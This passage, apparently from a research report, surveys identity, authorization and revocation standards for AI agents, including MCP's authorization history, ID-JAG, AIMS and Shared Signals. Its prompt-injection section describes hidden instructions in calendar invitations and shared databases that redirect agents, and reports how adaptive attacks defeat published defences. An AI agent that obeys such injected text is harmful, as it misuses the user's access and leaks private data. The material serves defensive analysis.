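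Companies probably didn't improve that much in a few months. The earlier question was stricter because it asked about reliable tracing across all environments. Baron's 69% combines the 44% who agreed "somewhat" with the 25% who agreed "strongly", and the second figure is close to the earlier survey's 28%. Perhaps a quarter of organisations can reliably trace what their agents do, and many others can do it some of the time.

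Summaries can also make a result sound worse than it is. According to Baron's opening summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish human from agent activity. In the underlying answers, 32% could distinguish them "very clearly", so the 68% presumably includes some who could do it reasonably well.

Surveys about replacing credentials also seem to conflict. *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap* (Schneider, 2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 92% of organisations failed to replace machine credentials at least every 90 days. In Baron's survey, 37% replaced agents' credentials at least weekly. Both could be true, because the SANS figure covers all machine credentials and may count an organisation as failing if it misses some of them. An organisation that replaces its agents' credentials every week could still fail because of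 older keys it has forgotten.

The Cloud Security Alliance published at least two more sponsored surveys in April 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes one for Zenity, which sells security and governance software for AI. The other, for Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, found unknown agents at 82% of organisations, according to a second Cloud Security Alliance release (2026). Each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem in the headline. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsorship probably influences which questions get asked and which results reach the headline.

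### How many machine identities are there for each person?

Vendors often show the scale of the problem with the ratio of non-human to human identities, but their figures differ so much that they are of little use.

Four companies that sell identity security have estimated the ratio of non-human to human identities. Veza analysed accounts at large organisations and found a ratio of 17 to 1, according to Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*. Schneider cites a 2025 CyberArk survey that put it at 82 to 1. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*, a survey of 2,930 security leaders, puts it at 109 to 1. Entro Security examined 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025 and found a ratio of 144 to 1, according to Cabra's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*. For a firm with 1,000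 employees, these ratios imply anything from 17,000 to 144,000 non-human identities.

Two other surveys are even harder to reconcile. Nearly half of the organisations in ManageEngine's Identity Security Outlook 2026 had more than 100 non-human identities for every human one, according to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*. But ConductorOne (2026), another identity company, surveyed 508 leaders at large US organisations, and only 47% reported having more non-human identities than human ones.

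Definitions probably explain part of the difference. One company may count every certificate and temporary token, while another counts only service accounts. A few organisations with very large cloud systems can also pull up an average. Many respondents are also likely to be guessing, since only 22% of those in ConductorOne's survey claimed full visibility of their non-human identities. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey expected human identities to grow by 56% in a year. Very few companies expect to hire that fast, so either these respondents were counting customers and contractors or the forecast is unreliable.

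Even an accurate ratio would be of little use for understanding agents, because it counts them together with service accounts, keys and certificates that companies have used for decades. A count of agents alone would be more useful, but most companies couldn't supply one. In the survey Strata paid for, only 21% kept an up-to-date inventory of their agents.

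## What tools exist for securing agents, and do they work together?

Most of the weaknesses described so far have at least one tool that addresses them. Within one company, the tools work together fairly well because many build on OAuth or SPIFFE. Between companies, they work only where both sides have agreed in advance to trust the same login system, exchange the same warnings or use the same terms. No tool reliably stops prompt injection, though some limit the harm it can do.

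### Agent registries

A company can't withdraw an agent's access if it doesn't know the agent exists. An agent registry lists each agent's identity, its access and the person responsible for it. If Dana's firm registered her travel assistant, then when she left, an administrator could switch it off without searching for its keys.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID adds agents to Entra, the login system that many companies use for their employees. Microsoft says it extends several controls from people to agents, including rules on when a login is allowed, detection of risky behaviour and limits on network access. The product is still changing. Microsoft labelled it a preview in early 2026 and scheduled the login rules and risk detection for general release from early July, according to its *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026). Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving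 from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) reports that Microsoft also retired Entra's agent registry on 1 May and moved the inventory of agents to a separate product, Agent 365.

Agents on other companies' platforms can also use Agent ID. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), which tracks edits to Microsoft's manuals, lists two methods. One is a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the agent and gets tokens for it. The other is federation, in which Entra accepts an identity that another platform has issued. Microsoft has published guides for agents on Amazon Bedrock and on n8n, an automation platform.

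The agent can therefore run elsewhere, but the inventory, login rules and risk warnings remain in the customer's Microsoft account. Okta sells a similar product, Okta for AI Agents, which lists agents in Okta's directory. If Dana's firm uses Entra and the travel company uses Okta, neither can normally look up the other's agents. A company's registry may also miss some of its own agents, such as a coding agent that runs under a developer's account on a laptop.

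### AIMS: treating agents as workloads

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, tries to assemble existing standards into a complete system for agents, called an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS is a model of the jobs that must be done, which a company could spread across several products. The table lists its parts, starting with those the others depend on.

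| Part | Job | Main standards or methods |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Give each agent one stable, unique name | WIMSE identifiers, including SPIFFE's |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a cryptographic key for a short time | Certificates and signed tokens |
| Provisioning | Check the agent and its surroundings, then issue and renew credentials | SPIFFE |
| Authentication | Prove to a service that the agent holds the key | Encrypted connections with certificates on both sides, or signed requests |
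| Authorization | Decide what the agent may do, and for whom | OAuth |
| Monitoring and remediation | Record actions and reduce access when something goes wrong | Shared Signals |
| Policy | Set the rules for all of the above | None; each company chooses |
| Compliance | Compare the records with the rules | None; each company or industry chooses |

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that, like any other, needs an identity. This lets companies reuse systems they already have, including SPIFFE. They call static API keys an antipattern because the keys don't identify the agent and are hard to replace.

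The draft also forbids giving credentials to the language model. The software around the model must hold them, so that injected text cannot make the model reveal a key. Injected text can still trick the agent into misusing its access, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

Treating agents as workloads does little about identity drift, in which an agent keeps its name after its abilities change. AIMS allows the credential issuer to check an agent's software and configuration before issuing credentials, but it does not require any particular check.

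The mechanism for human approval is also unfinished. If Dana clicks "allow" in the assistant's own window, under AIMS that does not count as authorization. The assistant must still obtain a grant from the authorization server, for example by having the server send a prompt to her phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such prompts is poorly suited to approvals needed midway through a task.

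Kasselman and colleagues published the first version of their draft in March 2026, and authors from OpenAI and Okta joined later. By 9 September, the IETF's WIMSE group, which works on workload identity, had adopted the draft and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims. It is now an official project of the group but not yet a standard.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an author at Anthropic, applies AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. A service that trusts the platform's signing key for a particular customer can accept any of that customer's agents. If Dana's firm created 500 agents on such a platform, the calendar service would need one arrangement instead of 500 registrations. Each agent would still have its own identifier, which the platform could never reassign.

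### ID-JAG: one login system approves the connection

Companies often use one identity provider, a central login system such as Entra or Okta, so that employees can log in once and open many outside applications. But when one application connects to another through OAuth, the identity provider usually has no record of the connection. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), which the industry promotes as Cross App Access, involves the identity provider in setting up these connections.

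Suppose the travel company already accepts logins from Dana's firm, as corporate travel services often do. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) sets out four steps for this case.

1. Dana logs in to her assistant through the firm's identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement that she has logged in.
2. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and requests access to the travel company. The provider checks that it issued the token to this assistant and applies the administrator's rules. It can refuse, or grant less than the assistant requested. If it agrees, it returns an ID-JAG, a signed token that names Dana, the assistant and the travel company and can list the permissions.
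3. The assistant sends the ID-JAG to the travel company's authorization server and proves its own identity with a separate credential. The server checks the signature, confirms that the ID-JAG names both the server and this assistant, and applies its own rules. It then issues an access token.
4. The assistant uses the access token to call the booking service.

Dana never sees a consent page at the travel company, and the travel company keeps control of its own access tokens.

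| | Stored API key | Consent screen for each application | ID-JAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the connection | Whoever creates the key | Dana | The firm's administrator |
| What the assistant keeps | A long-lived secret | An access token and often a refresh token | A short-lived grant and an access token |
| Whether the identity provider sees it | No | Usually not | Yes |
| How the firm cuts it off | Cancels the key at the service | Withdraws consent at each service | Stops issuing new grants |

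Employees at a firm with 1,000 people and ten connected services could face a total of 10,000 consent screens. With ID-JAG, an administrator could write ten rules instead. This avoids much of the consent fatigue and leaves no consent page for an impostor to exploit. But Dana may not know what her assistant can reach, and one careless rule could expose every employee's data at once.

With ID-JAG, the assistant still has to store a credential to identify itself in the third step. ID-JAG also doesn't cut off access instantly. In the draft's examples, the ID-JAG expires after five minutes, but the resulting access token lasts 24 hours. If Dana leaves on Friday afternoon, the firm can refuse new grants immediately, but a token issued that morning could keep working until Saturday morning.

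The larger limits are on who can use it. The travel company must already trust the firm's identity provider for logins. The assistant should also be able to keep a credential secret, which rules out many programs that run on a user's own computer. Parecki and colleagues say those programs should use the ordinary consent screen instead. Agents also can't pass an ID-JAG along a chain. If the travel company's agent calls a payment company, it needs a new grant from an identity provider that the payment company trusts.

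The draft also doesn't settle how to represent the agent separately from the application and the user. An ID-JAG has an optional field for the party acting on Dana's behalf, but the draft doesn't define how to check that field. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application could pair unrelated tokens, which is also a weakness of ordinary token exchange.

Parecki (2025), who works for Okta, reports that the IETF's OAuth group adopted ID-JAG in September 2025. ID-JAG was still a draft in 2026, but software already supports it. Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)* documents a library that connects ID-JAG to MCP, so a company's login system can approve access to an MCP server.

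### Policy decisions

The ID-JAG draft supports Rich Authorization Requests, which can state limits that an ordinary scope can't. The assistant's request might contain:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "travel_purchase",
  "actions": ["buy"],
  "item": "flight",
  "maximum": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "500"}
}]
```

The format is standard, but, as with scopes, each company defines its own terms. A rival travel company might call the purchase "trip_order" and count taxes differently.

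After the request arrives, the service can use AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, to query a separate policy system about whether to allow it. The service sends a subject (the assistant), an action (buy), a resource (the flight) and any relevant context (the price), and receives a yes or no. This lets the firm replace its policy system without rewriting every service that uses it.

Developers can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon created. A Cedar rule could let the assistant buy flights that cost $500 or less. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. Both are sensible defaults for agents, which tend to try whatever is available.

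With AuthZEN, an application can send the same authorization request to Cedar or to a competitor. But two companies can both support AuthZEN and still not understand each other's names for actions and resources. AIMS leaves the format of the rules out of scope, on the grounds that the rules depend heavily on local risks and regulations. That is reasonable within a company, but without a shared format, the travel company can't read the firm's rules to check whether a purchase complies.

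### Revocation with Shared Signals

When Dana's account closes on Friday, her firm can notify other companies through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard also developed at the OpenID Foundation. Her firm's login system sends a signed event, such as "account disabled" or "session revoked", to each service that has subscribed. The service can then end her sessions and discard her assistant's tokens. This could close most of the 24-hour gap in the ID-JAG example.

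AIMS requires a service that receives such an event to stop using the cancelled access without undue delay, but subscribing to events is optional. The sender and receiver must also set up the connection beforehand and agree on how to identify people and agents. Otherwise, a travel company that knows the assistant by another name can't tell that an event about "agent 4471" refers to it.

A payment company two steps away probably has no connection with Dana's firm. The travel company would have to forward the event, or the payment company would have to rely on short token lifetimes. Shared Signals therefore works best between companies with a lasting relationship.

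### Gateways and sandboxes

A gateway is a program that an agent's calls pass through on their way to tools. It can hold the real credentials, check each call against the firm's rules and keep a record. Dana's firm could use one to block unapproved MCP servers, or to stop an approved server from moving to a new host unnoticed.

A gateway works only if the agent can't bypass it, so the firm could run the assistant in a sandbox that can contact only the gateway. The sandbox also removes ambient authority, such as saved cards and open sessions.

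Strict sandboxes interfere with some work. A coding agent often needs to download other people's software, and each website it can reach may also be a way to leak data. If the agent can upload files to a public code repository, an attacker may be able to make it publish the firm's secrets there.

Both tools protect the company that installs them. The travel company can't tell from an ordinary request whether Dana's assistant runs in a sandbox or on an unprotected laptop. AIMS lets a credential carry evidence about the agent's surroundings, but it doesn't specify a format for that evidence or which evidence another company should accept.

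### Do defences against prompt injection work?

Developers have tried to stop prompt injection by training models to resist it, changing how they present outside text to the models, and filtering out suspicious text. Many of these defences looked excellent in tests against a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can revise an attack after it fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to make a model break its own rules. The attackers had ample computing power and adapted their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers for the majority had reported success rates near zero. One defence marks which text comes from outside, and another repeats the user's request after that text. Fixed attacks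 succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, and adapted ones more than 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task.

Newer models are harder to fool but still vulnerable. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks and allowed up to 64 attack attempts on each. The original attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. Once adapted, they succeeded on 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five. The attacker often changed only the agent's answer, which may be less serious than an unwanted purchase. When the goal was to change something in an application, the success rate against Sonnet 5 was 8%.

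*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports results for a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. In one scenario, the user asks for a tutoring session and the injected text is meant to make the agent record a health measurement. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 66 of 100 scenarios, while the six other models each resisted in 1 to 10.

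The attacker's ability made a large difference. Within 150 attempts, weaker Gemini models almost never fooled Gemini 4 Argon, but another copy of Gemini 4 Argon fooled it in 13 scenarios. A defence that holds this year may therefore fail against next year's attackers. However, Kurakin and colleagues gave the attackers harmless goals and switched off Google's defences outside the model. A finished product might do better, particularly if the model recognises harmful requests.

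The number of attempts matters too. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time:

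1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The lower figure suggests some situations were much harder to attack than others. But even a 4.7% rate is worrying for an agent that reads thousands of messages from strangers.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions and restricts the actions available to it. Progent checks each tool call against explicit rules. CaMeL uses separate models for planning and for reading outside text, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program that lists the steps. The reading model cannot change the program or choose tools.

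With CaMeL, Dana's assistant might plan to read her calendar, find three free days and search for flights. The second model would then read the malicious invitation and extract its date. The hidden instruction to invite an outsider could not add a step to the plan, but it might still make the second model report the wrong date, and Dana could end up with a flight on the wrong day.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences under adaptive attack. The attacker had only six rounds of revision and saw only whether each attack worked. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

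| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions to a plan, with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without any defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Ma and three of Ma's colleagues have a stake in the comparison because, between them, they helped build three of the ten defences. But two of those three, PIGuard and DRIFT, had obvious weaknesses in the comparison.

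Protection often made the agents less useful. With PIGuard and ProtectAI, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters also removed text the agents needed. DRIFT cut the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent cut it by at most 7. CaMeL cut it the most on four of the five models. CaMeL's designers reported a smaller loss with a stronger model, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Under attack, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text.

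Vague instructions made attacks easier. When users left the choice of action to an outside document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, adapted attacks beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time. When users specified the action and all its details, the attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time. An attack on a to-do list can look like another item on the list, leaving nothing suspicious to filter out. Progent and DRIFT resisted these attacks better because they often prevented the list from triggering any changes, which presumably also left some genuine items undone.

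The evidence for restricting actions is promising but limited. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, where it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one handwritten template.

*INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, tested Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on five models and found no clear reduction in attacks in nine of ten comparisons. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured usefulness. They adapted both defences to agents that run commands on a computer, and caution that the results may not apply to other versions. Still, one would expect rules about tools to work poorly for such agents, because a single command-line tool can read a file, delete it or send it to a stranger.

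These defences also tend to work only within a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attack in which one agent reads a hidden instruction in a database and passes the text to an email agent. The email agent's planning model treats the text as a trusted request and sends private information to the attacker. Each agent may separate trusted from untrusted text internally, but the message between them doesn't show which text is untrusted. A2A and MCP have no standard field that would carry this information between Dana's assistant and the travel company's agent.

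### Do the tools work as a set?

A single booking can use several of the tools. Dana's assistant could identify itself with a SPIFFE credential and present an ID-JAG to show that it acts for her. A Rich Authorization Request could state the $500 limit, and the travel company could use AuthZEN to check the purchase against a Cedar policy. If Dana left the firm, Shared Signals could alert the travel company. AIMS recommends much of this combination, and OAuth connects most of the parts.

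| Function | Shared standard | Maturity in 2026 | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | None in common use | Commercial products, still changing | One company's account with one vendor |
| Short-lived credentials | SPIFFE | Widely deployed | One organisation, or several that have agreed to trust each other's identities |
| Complete identity system | AIMS | IETF working group draft | Mostly one organisation; uses ID-JAG and similar grants beyond it |
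| Cross-application grants | ID-JAG | IETF working group draft, with early software | Applications that trust the same identity provider |
| Detailed permissions | Rich Authorization Requests | Published in 2023 | Services that define the same terms |
| Policy decisions | AuthZEN for the question; none for the rules | Cedar and other policy systems are in use | Usually one organisation |
| Revocation | Shared Signals | Published specifications; subscribing is optional | Companies that have set up a connection |
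| Gateways and sandboxes | None for proving their use to outsiders | Available now | The organisation that installs them |
| Prompt injection defences | None | Mostly research systems and vendors' own safeguards | One agent |

The combination would work best for a company and a regular supplier, whose engineers can agree on identity providers, permissions and signals when they sign the contract. Even then, two products may implement different options of the same standard. The OpenID Foundation's IPSIE group (Interoperability Profiling for Secure Identity in the Enterprise) tries to solve this by choosing a common set of options for business software. A common set could save the engineers a lot of work, but the travel company still wouldn't know what a stranger's spending limit means.

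It also wouldn't complete the chain to the payment company, which may receive a valid grant that doesn't prove that the original limit was $500. The token chains in Reece's requirements and Asor's design address this, but the products and drafts in the table don't supply them ready-made.

### Consumers' agents and unknown organisations

At home, Dana has no administrator to register her assistant, write its rules or notify shops when she stops using it. She might ask it to buy shoes from a shop she has never visited. The assistant could use an ordinary consent screen if the shop offers one, or log in with her password if it doesn't.

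ID-JAG is not restricted to employers. A shop that lets customers log in through a large technology company could, in principle, accept grants from that company too. But somebody would have to set the rules that an administrator sets at work. If Dana set them, she would again have to make decisions about each application. If the technology company set them, it would control which assistants could shop where and see many of the places they went.

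The travel company has no existing basis for trusting agents from organisations it doesn't know. Under ID-JAG, it has to configure each identity provider it trusts. SPIFFE, AIMS and Carleton's proposal can all produce signatures it could verify, but only after it has decided whose signatures to trust.

Until then, the travel company can treat the agent much as it would an anonymous visitor. It can show the agent flight prices, limit how often it sends requests, and require payment before issuing a ticket. These measures protect the company reasonably well, but they do little for Dana if her assistant books the wrong flight.

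## Why do security tools and standards arrive after the capabilities they protect?

MCP's specification existed for almost five months before it contained any rules for logging in. Developers then had to adopt those rules and implement them correctly, and both steps have taken longer than writing the first rules did. Faster standards bodies would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### How quickly did MCP get its rules?

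The first specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 5 November 2024. Its *Overview* (2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core, invited developers to help design them, and let each client and server agree on their own method. Zhou and colleagues trace the omission to MCP's origins as a way to connect tools on the user's own computer, where a login often adds little. The omission mattered more once people began to offer servers over the web.

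| Revision | Days since the first | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | 0 | No common rules |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | Optional OAuth 2.1 framework with PKCE; dynamic client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | 225 | Servers can name a separate login system; clients must request each token for a particular server, which must check that the token is meant for it |
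| 25 November 2025 | 385 | Client ID Metadata Documents become the recommended way to register |
| 28 July 2026 | 630 | Clients must check which login system sent a reply, if the reply names one; dynamic client registration deprecated |

The March rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) made clients look for the login system at the MCP server's own web address, although many companies already ran one elsewhere. The June revision fixed this. It also made clients state which server each token was for, which Model Context Protocol (2025) describes as a way to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens.

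The Model Context Protocol still marked its authorization rules as optional in July 2026. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth 2.1 as mandatory from March 2025, but that requirement applies only to those who choose to follow the rules.

MCP's rule for logins took 141 days to write, while its rule for checking who sent a reply took 630. The login rule was written quickly for a standard. OAuth 2.1, which MCP has relied on since March 2025, was still an IETF draft in July 2026.

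### Adoption and correct implementation

Fourteen months after MCP got its first login rules, Zhou and colleagues reported that 30% of the public servers they found used OAuth and 41% had no login. A single survey can't show how long adoption takes, especially since some servers never need a login and many may have been only weeks old. But developers of new servers could have followed the rules from the start, so it's discouraging that so many did not.

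Adoption is much faster for the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. MCP's maintainers finished a trial version of the July revision on 21 May 2026 and expected the main libraries to support it within ten weeks (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Operators then have to install the new library, connect a login system and test the result. Even Anthropic, which created MCP, was still rolling out support in its Claude products on release day.

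Old methods also remain in use because clients have to work with servers that haven't changed. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives clients an order of preference: an existing registration, a Client ID Metadata Document, dynamic registration, and finally asking the user. Dana's assistant can still fall back on the deprecated method when it connects to an older server.

A separate problem is that developers who build login systems do not always implement existing rules correctly. MCP has required PKCE since March 2025, yet 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth did not use it securely. The March text also required servers that linked two logins to keep a secure record of which tokens belonged together, and some of the 119 failed to do this too.

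The most common flaw, found in 114 of the 119 servers, is that an anonymous newcomer can register any return address. The March text told servers to check return addresses, but the only specific test it gave was that an address use HTTPS or be on the user's own computer. An impostor's website can also use HTTPS, so many of these servers could have passed that test and still been unsafe.

MCP's maintainers have since added a safeguard against faulty software. Under a policy introduced with the July revision, a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the project has a matching test. The maintainers also use these tests to score the official libraries, which should expose any library that skips a check but won't reveal whether an operator has turned the check off.

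### What have standards bodies done?

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. According to CADE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to support interoperability and security*, the initiative supports industry-led standards, encourages open-source protocols, and funds or conducts research on agents' security and identity. NIST planned to publish guidelines and hold listening sessions on what prevents different sectors from adopting agents.

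NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published its concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, fifteen months after MCP's first specification. In it, Booth and colleagues asked the public basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last longer than one task. They plan to build example systems from commercial products and write a practical guide, initially covering only agents inside enterprises.

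The IETF has divided the work among several groups. One of them, Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN), was still a proposal in August 2026, but IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) lists it as an active group with an approved charter, last updated on 22 October. DAWN will design a way for software to find an agent and learn how to contact it. Dana's assistant might use it to find all the agents the travel company offers its customers.

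DAWN won't help the assistant decide whether to trust them. Its charter excludes managing agents' identities and evaluating trust, and it covers connections across the public internet only between parties that already have a trust relationship. According to IETF minutes (2026), one participant at a July meeting on the proposal complained that the group would solve the easy problem and had no plan for the difficult ones. Charles Eckel, a member of the committee that approves charters, saw the narrow scope as an advantage. In his IETF ballot comment, he noted that it kept DAWN focused and left identity to other groups, such as WIMSE, which has since adopted AIMS.

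The same ballot shows how a security goal can disappear before anyone writes the standard. The draft charter said the group would "consider" protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the information exchanged. Another committee member, Roman Danyliw, objected that this wording would let the group ignore both. The approved charter requires integrity, so that nobody can alter the information unnoticed, but no longer mentions confidentiality.

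China has announced a seven-part national standard for connecting AI agents, which includes a single framework for managing their identities. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, citing the South China Morning Post, calls it China's first national standard on the subject. Estonia also plans to give agents digital identities.

| Effort | Status in late 2026 | What it leaves unsolved |
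|---|---|---|
| NCCoE project | Concept paper in February, design principles in October, practical guide still planned | Untrusted agents from outside the enterprise |
| IETF's DAWN | Chartered; an August draft schedule has the protocol ready for IETF review in December 2027 | Whether to trust an agent once found |
| IETF's WIMSE | Adopted AIMS as a working group draft by September | A shared format for companies' rules |
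| China's interconnection standard | Announced in seven parts | Whether services in other countries will accept its identities |

These efforts are converging on technical components. The NCCoE is considering MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE; AIMS combines OAuth with SPIFFE; and DAWN's charter favours existing IETF protocols. But they offer no common answer to whether company C should accept authority from a company it has never dealt with, and the NCCoE and DAWN have both set that question aside.

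Private groups are filling some gaps with new protocols. The American Arbitration Association is introducing one that records the legal terms of an agent's transaction, and the identity company Proof has launched x401, which lets a service request information about who authorised an agent. Both describe their protocols as complements to existing ones, and Proof intends to submit x401 to FIDO. This is better than rivalry, but a shop might still have to support several protocols to handle one purchase.

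### How does this compare with the pace of AI?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

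The NCCoE took fifteen months from MCP's first specification to publish a concept paper. The schedule in the IETF's August draft leaves DAWN about fourteen months between its charter and the deadline for its protocol. At METR's rate, fifteen months contains about four doublings:

15 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.2

2^4.2 ≈ 18

If models could handle one-hour tasks when the work started, they would be able to handle eighteen-hour tasks by the time it ended. The actual change has been about this large. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, the month MCP got its first login rules, and public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, though the later figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

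However, time horizons measure capability, not risk or deployment. A model with eighteen times the time horizon doesn't necessarily do eighteen times the harm, and companies may not use it for longer tasks. A better model also doesn't make every security standard obsolete. If the calendar service rejects tokens meant for other services, it will reject them from a very capable agent too.

Longer tasks do strain other controls. An agent that works for eighteen hours will outlast many access tokens and may need another permission partway through. The July revision of MCP clarified how clients request refresh tokens and add permissions without losing earlier ones (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). Both changes help long tasks continue, but they also stretch Dana's original consent further.

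Deployment has grown quickly by at least one measure. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monthly downloads of MCP's libraries had quadrupled since the start of the year. But automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents are in use.

### Who gains from security, and who pays?

NIST argues that companies are repeating a familiar pattern with agents by putting features and immediate value ahead of security. Managers have to show a return on AI spending.

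Economics offers a more general explanation. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, argued that adding security late can be rational. A company that wants its platform to become the standard needs outside developers to build for it, and strict security makes their work harder. The company therefore does better to attract developers first and add security after it has won the market.

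MCP fits this argument only partly. Its maintainers added login rules before most of its growth, and Model Context Protocol (2025) lists the authorization framework first among the major changes for March. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the July 2026 authorization changes as minor, and most of the nine major changes make servers easier to run at scale. This is weak evidence that the maintainers had lost interest in security, because "minor" may only mean that a change requires little new code. The argument fits server operators better, since an operator gains no users by checking return addresses correctly.

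Anderson's other main point was that security suffers when the people who could improve it don't bear the losses. In his best-known example, cash machine fraud, American banks that disputed a customer's claim had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer usually had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

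The same problem can affect an MCP server. If a proper login would cost the operator $3,000 and prevent $10,000 in expected losses, of which the operator would bear only $1,000 and its users the rest, adding it would save $7,000 overall but leave the operator $2,000 worse off. Many of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found also mainly harm people other than the operator who would pay to fix them. For example, an attacker who steals a code through a badly built scheduling server may gain access to Dana's calendar, which belongs to her firm and sits on another company's system.

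Losses falling on others can't explain everything, because companies are also careless with agents that could damage their own systems. A firm that gives a coding agent an employee's login would bear most of the losses itself. It probably takes that risk because the benefit is immediate and the loss is uncertain. In a comment on NIST's post, someone from the security company Atsign argued that written guidance won't change this, and that the safe method has to become the easiest one. Atsign sells such a method, but NIST reaches much the same conclusion about consumers' agents.

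### Why is it hard for companies to agree?

Some security tools help the first company that installs them, while others do little until many companies install them. Anderson and Tyler Moore used this difference in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) to explain why some internet security protocols spread and others stalled. SSH, which protects remote logins, spread because a company could install it on its own machines and benefit at once. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's system of names and addresses, does little for its first users because few others publish or check the signatures.

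A company benefits from giving each of its agents an identity even if no other company does the same, just as it would from installing SSH. A standard format for spending limits is more like DNSSEC, because a company gains nothing by using it until other companies can read it. This would explain why the tools for use inside one company are fairly mature, while those that would let strangers check each other's authority are mostly drafts.

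Standards also take longer when more people have to agree on them. MCP got its first login rules while it was still Anthropic's project. At the IETF, by contrast, participants at a July 2026 meeting considered a proposed working group on communication between agents, called agentproto. Hayes reports in Forkast, a trade publication, that they favoured creating the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38.

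The group's organisers had tried to keep the task manageable. In their IETF slides, they left finding agents to DAWN, identity to WIMSE, authorization to the OAuth group, and A2A and MCP to the Linux Foundation. They wrote that agentproto can coordinate with this work but "cannot direct it". This lets specialists handle each part, but no group is responsible for making sure the parts work together to check Dana's $500 limit.

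Disagreement between rivals can't explain the insecure MCP servers, though. Competing companies had already agreed on OAuth, and MCP already contained the rules that the servers broke.

### Does the technology change too fast?

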